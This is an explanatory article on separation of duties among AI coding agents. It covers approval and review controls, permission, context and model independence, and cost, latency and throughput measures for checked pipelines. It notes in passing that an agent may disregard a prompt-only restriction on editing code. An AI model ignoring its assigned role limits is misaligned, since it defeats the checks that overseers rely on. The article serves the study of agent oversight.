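# Measuring the throughput cost of separation of duties among AI agents

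## Separation of duties and agent pipelines

Separation of duties is a control under which no single party can both make a change and approve it. In an accounts office, for example, a clerk enters a payment, and a colleague checks the invoice and releases the money. The colleague has a chance to notice if the clerk types an extra zero, and a clerk who invents a supplier needs a second person's cooperation to pay it.

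Software teams apply the same rule to code. A programmer who finishes a change opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared program, and somebody else reads and approves it before it goes in. Increasingly the programmer is an agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a command line. GitHub, which hosts code for other organizations, offers an agent called Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when Copilot finishes a task and asks the person who set it for a review, that person's approval does not count toward the number the project requires, so another reviewer must approve. The likely reason is that whoever asked for the change and steered the agent helped make it, much as a manager who dictates a payment to a clerk should not be the one to release it.

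### Origins and purposes

Bankers and bookkeepers split duties long before computers existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information, and one of them, separation of privilege, is close to the modern rule of separation of duties. The principle is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Different programs, organizations or individuals can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or disloyal keyholder is enough to expose what the lock protects. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

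David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the idea to business records in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policy. They argued that military systems mostly guard secrets, while businesses care more about integrity, meaning whether their books are true. Buying an item involves ordering it, recording its arrival, recording the invoice and authorizing payment. One person who does all four can pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrive, and the books will still balance. The paper prompted a three-day meeting that October, whose proceedings appear in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

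The current official wording of separation of duties is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that US federal agencies and many firms use. A minor release in August 2025 revised other controls but not AC-5. AC-5 requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define who may access what so that those duties stay separate. NIST adds, for example, that the staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit of them.

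Separation of duties is meant to catch errors and to prevent abuse by one party, but the sources weight these purposes differently. Saltzer and Schroeder list accidents and breaches of trust together. NIST's discussion of AC-5 covers only abuse, and describes the control only as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", since two people who agree to cheat can defeat any two-person rule.

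Catching errors depends on how well the approver reads, and an approver who approves everything without reading it catches none. Preventing abuse depends more on whether the separation is enforced, and even an approver who rarely checks deters some abuse, as long as the cheat can't predict when the approver will look. Ordinary tasks produce enough errors to count, but abuse is rare, so an experiment on ordinary tasks can make a control look useless if its main purpose is to prevent abuse.

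### The stages of a pipeline

A pipeline is the ordered series of stages that a change passes through, from request to release. Separation of duties requires only a writer, who produces the change, and an approver. Firms add checking roles, which review, test or scan another party's work. A branch is a working copy of the code kept separate from the main copy, and merging adds a branch's changes to the main copy. The table below shows a strict division of duties.

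| Stage | May read | May change | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The full request and the code | Nothing in the code | A written plan |
| Write | The plan and one project's code | One branch | The saved changes |
| Review | The request, the change and the code around it | Nothing | A verdict, with comments |
| Test | The request and the code | Test files only | The test results |
| Security scan | The change and the outside packages it uses | Nothing | A list of findings |
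| Approve | Everything above | Nothing | Approval of one exact version |
| Merge | The approval and the results | The main branch, using the approved version only | The record of the merge |

OpenAI's *Building an AI-native engineering team* describes a planning stage in which an agent compares the specification with the existing code, flags ambiguities and breaks the work into parts, and people check the result. If the request is for a shop's checkout page to refuse negative quantities, the agent might ask whether a refund counts as one. A wrong answer at this stage can cause a lot of rework, because every later role may work from it.

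The writer then edits the code. GitHub's *Application card* for its agents describes the limits on one such writer, Copilot's cloud agent. The agent can reach only the project it is working on, can push changes to only one branch, which can't be the default, and receives only the passwords and keys that someone has specifically added to its environment. It signs its changes as author, lists the person who started the task as co-author, and links to its session log, so an investigator can later trace any line it changed to the agent, the person and the log.

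A reviewer reads the change and accepts it, rejects it or, in some designs, rewrites it. Rewriting is hard to reconcile with separation of duties, because nobody has yet reviewed the reviewer's own edits. GitHub's reviewing agent avoids this problem by leaving comments and suggested changes, which a person can apply with a couple of clicks. GitHub also tells customers to use the agent in addition to human review.

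OpenAI's guide suggests that an agent write tests as a separate step, and that the team confirm the new tests fail before anyone builds the feature. If a test for rejecting negative quantities passes while the checkout page still accepts them, the test doesn't work. Yet the guide's chapter on building lists writing tests alongside the implementation, in a single workflow, as one of the strengths of agents. This is faster, but it gives the agent that makes the change control over the evidence for it.

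Security scanning also separates duties only partly. Copilot's cloud agent scans its own new code for vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and keys, and known flaws in outside packages, then tries to fix what it finds. The scanners are separate programs, so the agent doesn't rely on its own judgment to check its work, but no separate role is responsible for the scanning.

The approval and merge steps enforce separation of duties, and how well they do so depends on exactly what the approver signs. If the signature covers "the checkout change" in general, the writer can make another edit after approval. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime (the software in which agents operate) that prevents this by having each approval name the exact bytes it covers. The runtime also supports, but does not require, an arrangement in which a builder agent cannot run the program it has built. A runner agent receives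 the program with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and cannot alter the program.

A change rarely passes through every stage in the table on the first attempt. If a reviewer rejects it or a test fails, it goes back to the writer, and the later stages have to run again.

### When agents hold the roles

Clerks and colleagues are different people, with different training and separate reputations to lose. Agents don't automatically differ in these ways. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built over five months, in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of the application, the tests, and the configuration of the automated system that builds and checks the code. The team estimated that this took about a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have. People steered, but one system produced both the work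 and the means of checking it. Separation can be even weaker in research settings, and *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that in many benchmarks, only a prompt stops one model from planning, editing and certifying the same solution.

The worry is that copies of one model may share blind spots. Some arithmetic, with invented figures, shows what is at stake. Suppose a writer leaves a fault in 10 percent of its changes and a reviewer misses 20 percent of faults. The share of all changes that are faulty and still pass review is then

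P(fault) × P(miss, given a fault) = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02,

or 2 percent. This holds only if 20 percent is the miss rate on *this writer's* faults. A firm might have measured it on faults that human programmers made. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer, the misreading that produced the fault can also make the fault look right, and the miss rate could be far higher. At 80 percent, 8 percent of changes go out faulty, and the firm has paid for a reviewer that removes a fifth of the faults when it expected four-fifths.

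That is a reason to measure, but it is far from proof that same-model review is worthless. Two runs of the same model differ by chance, so the second can catch a slip that it would not have made itself. Checking may also be easier than writing, and human colleagues who trained together share blind spots too. The main concern is a systematic misunderstanding, which a copy is likely to repeat however many times the firm runs it.

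Using agents instead of people changes the cost of separation as much as its reliability. Separation among people requires salaries and waiting, and OpenAI says the average developer spends two to five hours a week on code review. Separation among agents uses minutes and tokens, the word fragments by which providers meter their models. GitHub charges customers AI credits for each Copilot review. A manager can see what such a check costs per change, and can run it three times or switch it off without hiring or dismissing anyone. The check can increase latency, the time one change takes from start to acceptance, without reducing throughput, the accepted changes per unit of time, by as much, because agents can work on many changes at once. In its guide, OpenAI acknowledges that code review does not necessarily speed up pull requests, but says that it prevents defects and outages. OpenAI is a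 vendor describing its own experience, and it gives no figure for the defects.

### Three kinds of independence

Whether a checking role is worth its price depends on how independent it is of the writer, and "independent" covers three separate things.

Independence of permissions means that the system gives the roles different rights, so that the writer cannot approve and the reviewer cannot edit. *ContextNest* (2026), which describes a system governing the documents that agents may rely on, puts the rule as a formula. If α(v) is the author of version v, then whoever moves v from draft to published must satisfy

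principal ≠ α(v),

where a principal is any person or account that can act in the system. The check sits at the interface through which every change of status passes, and not in the screen that users see, so a misbehaving program cannot get around it. A role with limits of this sort is an enforced role. A prompt-only role has nothing but an instruction ("you are the reviewer; do not edit the code"), which a model may disregard. L3M adds a rule against self-promotion: an agent can grant permissions to the agents it starts, and never to itself.

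The inequality compares identities and nothing else, though. Two accounts that run the same model on the same notes satisfy it perfectly.

Independence of context means that the checking agent does not inherit the writing agent's conversation. It sees the request and the change but not the reasoning that connects them, so it may read the request differently. OpenAI's advice to generate tests in a separate session from the feature is one example. Starting fresh uses more tokens because the agent has to read the code again.

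Independence of model means that different models fill the roles. A close parallel is a NIST control on filtering information that passes between secure systems. Under that control, redundant filters are independent only if they use different code bases and supporting libraries, such as two image filters built on different vendors' software, and also run as separate processes. Two copies of one model in separate containers would meet the second condition but not the first. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism also supports using different models, because the less machinery users share, the fewer of them a mistake in it can harm. Using a second vendor does not guarantee independence, however, because rival firms may have trained their models on much of the same public code.

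A pipeline can have independence of model, permissions or context without the other two. Two different models that share one conversation and can both edit the code are independent only in model. Two copies of one model with separate accounts and separate histories are independent in permissions and context. A human approver can be independent in all three, provided the approver reads the code itself and not just the agent's summary of it.

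Official guidance has yet to settle which kinds of independence a firm needs. AC-5 requires only access rules, which provide independence of permissions, and NIST's discussion describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles". One auditor could accept two copies of one model as different roles, while another might reject them because they are not different individuals. NIST plans versions of the catalog for single agents and for teams of agents under *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI). As of October 2026, only the version for predictive AI had even an outline in circulation. Level 4 of the *Source* requirements in SLSA, a specification for guarding software against tampering, leaves less room for interpretation because it requires two trusted *persons* to review every change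 to a protected branch.

Firms are already trading separation of duties for speed. By default, the automated jobs that test Copilot's changes do not start until a person clicks a button, because those jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub let project administrators turn that step off, saying that it slows feedback on whether the agent's work passes its tests (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). An administrator deciding whether to do so needs to know how many minutes the step adds and how much harm it prevents. The same questions apply to every role in the pipeline, as does the question of who would keep a role that a competitor can leave out.

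## Deciding what to count: success, cost, delay and throughput

An approval step can cost little money and take a long time without affecting how many changes are finished per hour. A single figure for "the cost" of separating duties therefore depends heavily on what is counted. Six measures cover most of what a firm needs to know.

### The six measures

The success rate is the share of attempted changes that turn out correct:

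success rate = correct changes ÷ changes attempted.

To compare two pipelines, researchers have to judge correctness the same way for both. They usually use a fixed grader, which runs tests the agents never see on the finished code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5, alone and in every pairing of writer and reviewer, and ran the same hidden tests on all the final programs.

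A fixed grader is consistent but can be wrong. The evaluation group METR recruited four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, to review changes that agents had written. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments, so newer ones may do better.

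Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the task description, and others have tests that pass incomplete fixes. Errors that affect both pipelines equally shrink the measured gap between them but don't reverse it. The problem is worse when a reviewer brings a change closer to the written request but further from an unstated detail that the tests require, because the grader then counts good reviewing as harm.

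For money, the useful measure is cost per correct accepted change: all spending, including spending on rejected drafts, divided by the number of changes that are both accepted and correct. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, derive a version for a single problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/R, so

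cost-of-pass = C ÷ R.

They estimate R by running a model on the same problem several times, and C by multiplying the average number of tokens by the price and adding any charges for outside tools. The formula leaves out the cost of recognizing the first success. An unchecked writer can't identify which of its attempts was right, so its bad changes go out too, and C ÷ R gives only the money spent per good change.

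For latency, what matters is the longest chain of dependent stages, because stages that don't need each other's output can run at the same time. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, set this beside the rule for cost:

latency = the largest sum of stage times along any path from start to finish

cost = the sum of the costs of all stages.

A two-minute scan that runs beside a six-minute test thus adds money and no time.

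The slowest stage sets throughput. If a stage has n workers, takes t minutes per visit and handles each accepted change v times on average, it can deliver n ÷ (t × v) changes a minute, and

throughput = the smallest value of n ÷ (t × v) among the stages.

Industry usage blurs delay and throughput. DORA, a research program on software delivery, defines throughput as the number of changes that can move through a system over a period, yet it counts change lead time, which is a latency, as a throughput metric (Harvey, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*). This may do little harm for a human team, since DORA finds that its metrics are correlated for most teams. With agents, delay and throughput diverge more easily, because a firm can start ten more writers in a minute without making any one change arrive sooner.

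Human minutes per change is the time people spend on the pipeline divided by the number of accepted changes. That time should include answering agents' questions and reading changes that people then reject. METR's reviewers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Both numbers are sensible for any firm to collect.

Escaped defects are faults that pass every check and reach users, here counted per 100 released changes. An experimenter can find them right away by running the hidden tests on accepted changes. In a firm, they surface over months, so a fair count needs a fixed window, such as 90 days after release. DORA's change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, is easier to collect, but it misses a security hole that nobody notices for a year.

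### A pipeline with rework

Suppose a pipeline has the four stages below. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Minutes per visit | Cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | 10 | $1.00 |
| Reviewer | 4 | $0.50 |
| Tester | 6 | $0.30 |
| Security scan | 2 | $0.10 |

In each round, 30 percent of submissions go back to the writer and repeat every stage. All changes need a first round, 30 percent need a second, 9 percent a third, and so on, so the expected number of rounds is

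1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ... = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43.

One round costs $1.90, so an accepted change costs 1.90 × 1.43 = $2.71. If the stages run one after another, a round takes 22 minutes and an accepted change takes 22 × 1.43 = 31.4 minutes. If the three checks run side by side, a round takes the writer's 10 minutes plus the tester's 6, and an accepted change takes 16 × 1.43 = 22.9 minutes. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines "parallelism gain" as the summed time of all operations divided by the elapsed time, which here is 22 ÷ 16, or about 1.4. Running the checks in series could cost less than calculated here, because a pipeline could stop at the first failed check and avoid paying for the rest.

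The throughput figures assume that the stages work in parallel, so the writer starts the next change while the reviewer reads the last one. The writer is the slowest stage, spending 10 × 1.43 = 14.3 minutes on each accepted change, which limits throughput to 4.2 accepted changes an hour. The tester could handle 7.0, the reviewer 10.5 and the scanner 21. A writer with no checks would deliver 6.

All of that loss comes from rework. If no change needed rework, running the checks in series would still raise latency from 10 minutes to 22, but throughput would stay at 6 an hour. Running the checks in parallel cuts latency by more than a quarter and leaves throughput at 4.2 an hour. Adding a second writer raises throughput to 7.0 an hour, where the tester becomes the limit, and leaves latency unchanged.

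The same checks therefore look very different depending on the measure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, use the standard formula for overhead:

overhead = (team − single agent) ÷ single agent × 100%.

By that formula, the checks in the invented example add 171 percent to cost and reduce throughput by 30 percent. They add 214 percent to latency when run in series and 129 percent when run in parallel. Kim, Gu and colleagues applied the formula to turns, which are an agent's steps of reasoning and response. Teams with one agent directing the others averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. That is an overhead of 285 percent for almost the same success rate (46.3 percent against 46.6).

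The invented figures, including the 30 percent return rate, are in the range reported in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), where agents repaired rule violations in defective pull requests with and without feedback from an outside checker. With the checker, 14 percent of Fable 5.1 runs needed a second session, as did 33 percent of Haiku 4.5 runs and 37 percent of Sonnet 5.5 runs. Cost per change roughly doubled or tripled, rising from $0.91 to $1.73 for Fable, from $0.18 to $0.42 for Haiku and from $0.06 to $0.17 for Sonnet. The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that every round has the same 30 percent chance of failure. Changes that come back are probably harder than average, and if so the true number of rounds exceeds 1.43.

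Any measured overhead also includes some waste. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent about 5 percent of the cost of a task retrieving code it had already retrieved. In half of these cases the main agent was rereading what a helper agent had read and passed on only as a summary, which is a small example of the cost of separate contexts. Short instructions to curb such habits cut the cost of a task by 8 to 42 percent, depending on the set-up. A firm that measures an untuned pipeline may therefore blame separation of duties for costs it could remove.

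### Adding a human approver

Now suppose a person must approve each change after it passes the automated checks, spends 20 minutes on each one and never sends any back. Latency rises by at least 20 minutes. The approver can handle only 3 changes an hour, and so replaces the writer as the limit on throughput.

| | Writer alone | Checks in series | Checks in parallel | Parallel checks and a person |
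|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency, without queues (minutes) | 10 | 31.4 | 22.9 | 42.9 |
| Throughput (changes per hour) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Agent cost per accepted change | $1.00 | $2.71 | $2.71 | $2.71 |
| Human minutes per accepted change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A second writer or a faster tester would now add nothing to output. If the agents keep producing 4.2 changes an hour, the approver's backlog grows by 1.2 an hour. After an eight-hour day, about ten changes are waiting, which would take more than three hours to read. (Waiting-line formulas also predict the queues that form before an approver is fully busy.) A second approver would raise the human limit to 6 an hour and make the writer the bottleneck again. Harvey advises teams to find the most significant constraint and improve that one. In this pipeline, that is human approval until the firm adds the second approver, and the writer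 afterward.

Throughput also depends on where the human step comes in the process. If the person read every submission, including the 30 percent that are sent back, each accepted change would take 28.6 minutes of the person's time, and throughput would fall to 2.1 accepted changes an hour.

### The cost of a correct change

So far the example has counted accepted changes, right or wrong. Suppose that 70 percent of the writer's unchecked changes are correct, and that 90 percent of the changes accepted by the automated checks are. The cost per correct change is then

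unchecked: $1.00 ÷ 0.70 = $1.43

checked: $2.71 ÷ 0.90 = $3.02.

Checking now multiplies the cost by 2.1, compared with 2.7 when counting accepted changes. These rates fit the 30 percent return rate if, of every 100 submissions, the checks send back 23 of the 30 faulty ones and 7 of the 70 sound ones. Some of the rework therefore comes from false rejects.

The unchecked writer still looks better, and it delivers more correct changes per hour too, 4.2 against 3.8. But it also releases 1.8 faulty changes an hour, against 0.4 with the checks, and neither measure puts a price on those. A better question is what each avoided fault costs. Over 100 accepted changes the checks add $171 and bring the number of faulty changes down from 30 to 10, so

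cost per fault avoided = $171 ÷ 20 = $8.57.

The checks save money if a typical fault costs the firm more than $8.57 once it reaches users. Xiang and colleagues made a similar calculation with real prices. Each additional problem solved, net of the programs the reviewer broke, cost about $1.40 when Claude reviewed Codex's drafts and about $0.95 when Codex reviewed its own. Those problems were self-contained puzzles, and a change to a large codebase would presumably cost more to review.

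*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated mixed teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each, adding up developers' pay, agents' tokens and the cost of bugs that reach production. Those bugs were the main driver of cost, and the cheapest teams spent 61 percent of their agent budget on finding bugs. The results depend on the bug prices assumed in the simulation, so they are a good reason to count escaped bugs but a weak guide to what those bugs cost any particular firm.

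### Common counting errors

Human time is easy to leave out of the cost because, unlike tokens, it doesn't appear on the provider's bill. At an invented wage of $60 an hour, the approver's 20 minutes cost $20, over seven times the $2.71 for all the agents. In Herbold's model, developers spend time supervising five of the eight agent roles. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91 percent in teams that used AI heavily.

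Cost per attempt can rank two options in the wrong order when their success rates differ. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude alone cost more per problem than Codex alone ($0.226 against $0.190) but less per correct program ($0.247 against $0.265), because Claude solved 91.4 percent of the problems and Codex solved 71.6 percent.

The averaging method also affects the reported cost per success. Suppose the invented writer solves half of its tasks every time and the other half 40 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 70 percent, and dividing total spending by total successes gives $1.43. Averaging the cost-of-pass of each task gives $1.75, and a single task that the writer can never solve makes that average infinite. Either method is defensible, but a figure from one can't be meaningfully compared with a figure from the other.

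Averages also hide long waits. With the checks in parallel, 70 percent of the invented changes finish in 16 minutes, well under the mean of 22.9, but about one in 37 needs at least four rounds and takes 64 minutes or more. Even the mean is too low if stage times vary, because a parallel phase lasts as long as its slowest check. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which averages 4.96, while a single die averages 3.5. In *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), which describes a system that scores papers, a scoring call took 25 seconds on average, but the slowest 5 percent of calls took more than 49 seconds (the 95th percentile). Costs can vary even more. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the cost of the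 same coding task can differ up to 30-fold between runs. A firm should therefore run each task several times and report the median and the 95th percentile beside the mean.

The last error is to let the same kind of model both do the checking and judge whether the checking worked. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches (small code changes), 55 of which were wrong despite passing a benchmark's ordinary tests. At every setting, the reviewers accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong patches. The "wrong" label is debatable for 32 of the 55, because the original request may not require what the stricter tests check. Suppose a firm used such a reviewer to grade the invented writer, which makes 70 sound changes in every 100. If the grader accepted all the sound changes and 45 percent of the faulty ones, the firm would record a success rate of 83.5 percent instead of the true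 70. If the pipeline's own reviewer were a copy of the grader, both would miss many of the same faults, and the firm would count those as successes.

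## Comparing a team of agents fairly with a single agent

A team of agents usually spends more on a task than a single agent does, and extra spending tends to improve results for either. If a writer with three checking roles solves more tasks than a writer alone, the improvement may come from the roles or just from the extra spending. To tell which, an experimenter has to decide five things before seeing any results: the tasks and tools, the budget, how the single agent may use that budget, the grader, and the number of runs.

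### Setting up the comparison

The team and the single agent should attempt the same tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a benchmark on which single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, only because the single agents' tasks were mainly of the kind that uses the most tokens.

Both sides also need the same tools and basic instructions. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared one customer-service agent with a team of three in which a planner gave orders and only a database agent could carry them out. The planner never saw the tool descriptions that the single agent had, and the database agent followed exactly only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change a record. Yang and Shi report this flaw. A team with separated duties can't give every member every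 tool, but everything the single agent can read or run should be available to at least one team member, and the planner should at least know what it can ask for.

Matching the budget is harder because there are several to match. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, latency, independent attempts, and calls to outside tools such as test runners. No experiment can equalize all six, so the experimenter should declare in advance which ones count. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for rereading the same conversation. Yang and Shi matched the tokens written instead. For a firm, money is probably the better choice, since the firm pays for the rereading, which is part of the cost of independent context.

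A team and a single agent don't always need to use exactly the same resources for a fair comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the requirement depends on the claim. If a team does no better than a single agent that used no more resources, its coordination brought no gain. A team's win counts only if the single agent used at least as many resources as the team.

That single agent can spend the extra money on more attempts, longer reasoning or a stronger model. Take the invented pipeline again, in which a checked change costs $2.71 and an unchecked one $1.00. With $2.71, a single agent could make two attempts and have $0.71 left. If each attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time and the attempts fail independently, at least one is correct in

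1 − 0.3² = 91 percent

of cases, about the same as the 90 percent that the checks achieved. The true figure would be lower, because attempts by one model tend to fail on the same tasks, and something still has to pick out the good attempt for $0.71. Even so, the 20-point advantage of the checks over a single cheap attempt says little about whether checking is the best use of the money.

Published results show the same problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. One of the audited studies, by Choi and colleagues, had five agents debate for two rounds. Across 14 pairings of model and benchmark, a single attempt averaged 67.0 percent, the debate averaged 71.5 percent, and a majority vote among the agents' five answers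 from before the debate averaged 74.7 percent. The vote necessarily required less computation than the debate because it used only those initial answers.

How much less follows from a formula in *PACE*. If K agents debate for T rounds, each reading the others' messages from the previous round, the debate uses as many tokens as

K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

separate attempts, where r is the share of an attempt's tokens that the agent writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that comes to 10 + 10 = 20 attempts. The debate lost to a vote among five.

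Agents can't easily vote on code, because two correct patches rarely look alike. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a baseline of several separate attempts plus one call that reads them all and picks one or combines them. Few experimenters do this. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) surveys 25 papers on agents and code retrieval and finds that comparisons at equal cost are absent.

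A firm that has to separate duties anyway needs two baselines. Comparing the team with one cheap attempt by a single agent shows how much more the team costs. Comparing it with a single agent on the same budget shows whether separate roles reduce errors more than spending the same money on one agent. Neither comparison measures protection against abuse, because a single agent that matches the team's success rate can still approve its own changes.

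The grader must be independent of the team's own reviewers. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) adapts 250 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, for teams of four or five agents, each with private information and part of the authority to release the change. It scores SWE-bench's official tests separately from the team's approvals. Changes that span several components get through the approval process far more often than they pass the tests.

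Finally, the team and the single agent should each run every task more than once, because the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yang and Shi ran each of 50 tasks three times per system and averaged the three results before comparing the systems.

### The largest controlled comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim and colleagues, is the largest comparison of this kind. An earlier version from January 2026 had 180 configurations, each a single model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The revised version has 260, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) published it in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The revised version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench),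 and fixing reported issues in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Overhead | Success, all benchmarks | Success, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 7.2 | – | 46.6% | 52.2% |
| Independent | Three agents work apart, and nobody compares their outputs | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 49.4% |
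| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus messages among the agents | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 51.1% |

The overhead column again counts extra turns, although Kim and colleagues describe it in some places as messages between agents and in others as tokens. It can't count messages, because a single agent sends none and the formula would divide by zero. Token use grew somewhat less than turns did. Judging by the reported successes per thousand tokens, the centralized team used about 3.1 times as many tokens as a single agent, and the hybrid team about 4.8 times.

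Those ratios also cast doubt on whether the budgets were matched. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of iterations and the average number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. Yet the settings they list allow a single agent 10 iterations and three agents under an orchestrator up to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45. A larger budget for the teams would make their losses more convincing and their wins less so.

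Team scores ranged from 80.8 percent above the single agent's score to 70.0 percent below it. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the centralized team scored 63.1 percent and the single agent 34.9 percent. One agent could read regulatory filings while another looked at operations. The largest loss was in Minecraft planning, where independent agents scored 17.0 percent and a single agent 56.8 percent. Crafting an item there means looking up a recipe, moving the ingredients and pressing a button, and splitting these short steps among three agents only hinders the work.

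On SWE-bench Verified, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by a relative 2 to 15 percent. The centralized team is the closest to a pipeline with checking roles, though the study had no agent that could write but not approve. That team solved 91 of 180 tasks and the single agent solved 94, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. A firm shouldn't conclude much from a difference of three tasks, but the team took four times as many turns with no visible improvement.

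The best-known finding is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 percent of the tasks. Kim and colleagues derived this from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results, by finding the point where the estimated benefit of more agents (0.040) cancels the estimated penalty for a strong single agent (−0.236). The estimated benefit is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well above or below 45 percent. The estimated penalty is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks. The results still firmly support a different claim, that teams do well where single agents do well. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle.

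They also report that the rule predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks. But each time they compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat one noisy score by luck. Their detailed results allow a stricter comparison with the centralized team alone. Where the single agent scored above 45 percent, the team lost in all eight cases. Below 45 percent, the team won in five of nine cases, tied in two and lost in two. The evidence that teams do worse than a strong single agent is therefore better than the evidence that they improve on a weak one.

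Another often-quoted pair of numbers is the error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralized team. Error amplification estimates, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. The 17.2 doesn't mean that unchecked agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. By the averages in the table, independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks and a single agent 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.2. The lower error amplification for the centralized team does favor having an orchestrator check parallel work over leaving it unchecked, but it doesn't show that either arrangement beats a single agent.

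The fitted formula explains 37 percent of the variance between configurations on held-out data. A simpler formula that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so measuring messages, redundancy and error amplification barely improved the fit. The full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of held-out configurations. But when Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best for all three. Models stronger than any in the study have since been released. If teams do add less when the single agent is strong, they should add less on the same tasks today, though firms also give stronger agents harder tasks.

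### Newer matched-budget comparisons

Most newer comparisons favor the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0 percent, against 38.0 for the best team. With 100, it averaged 29.0, against 37.0, but the models barely reason at that budget.

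Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that team members pass on after reading C. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in front of it, and real models often overlook details in long texts, so a short, well-chosen message may serve them better. It also covers only information that was already in C. A tester that runs the program learns something new, although a single agent could run the same test.

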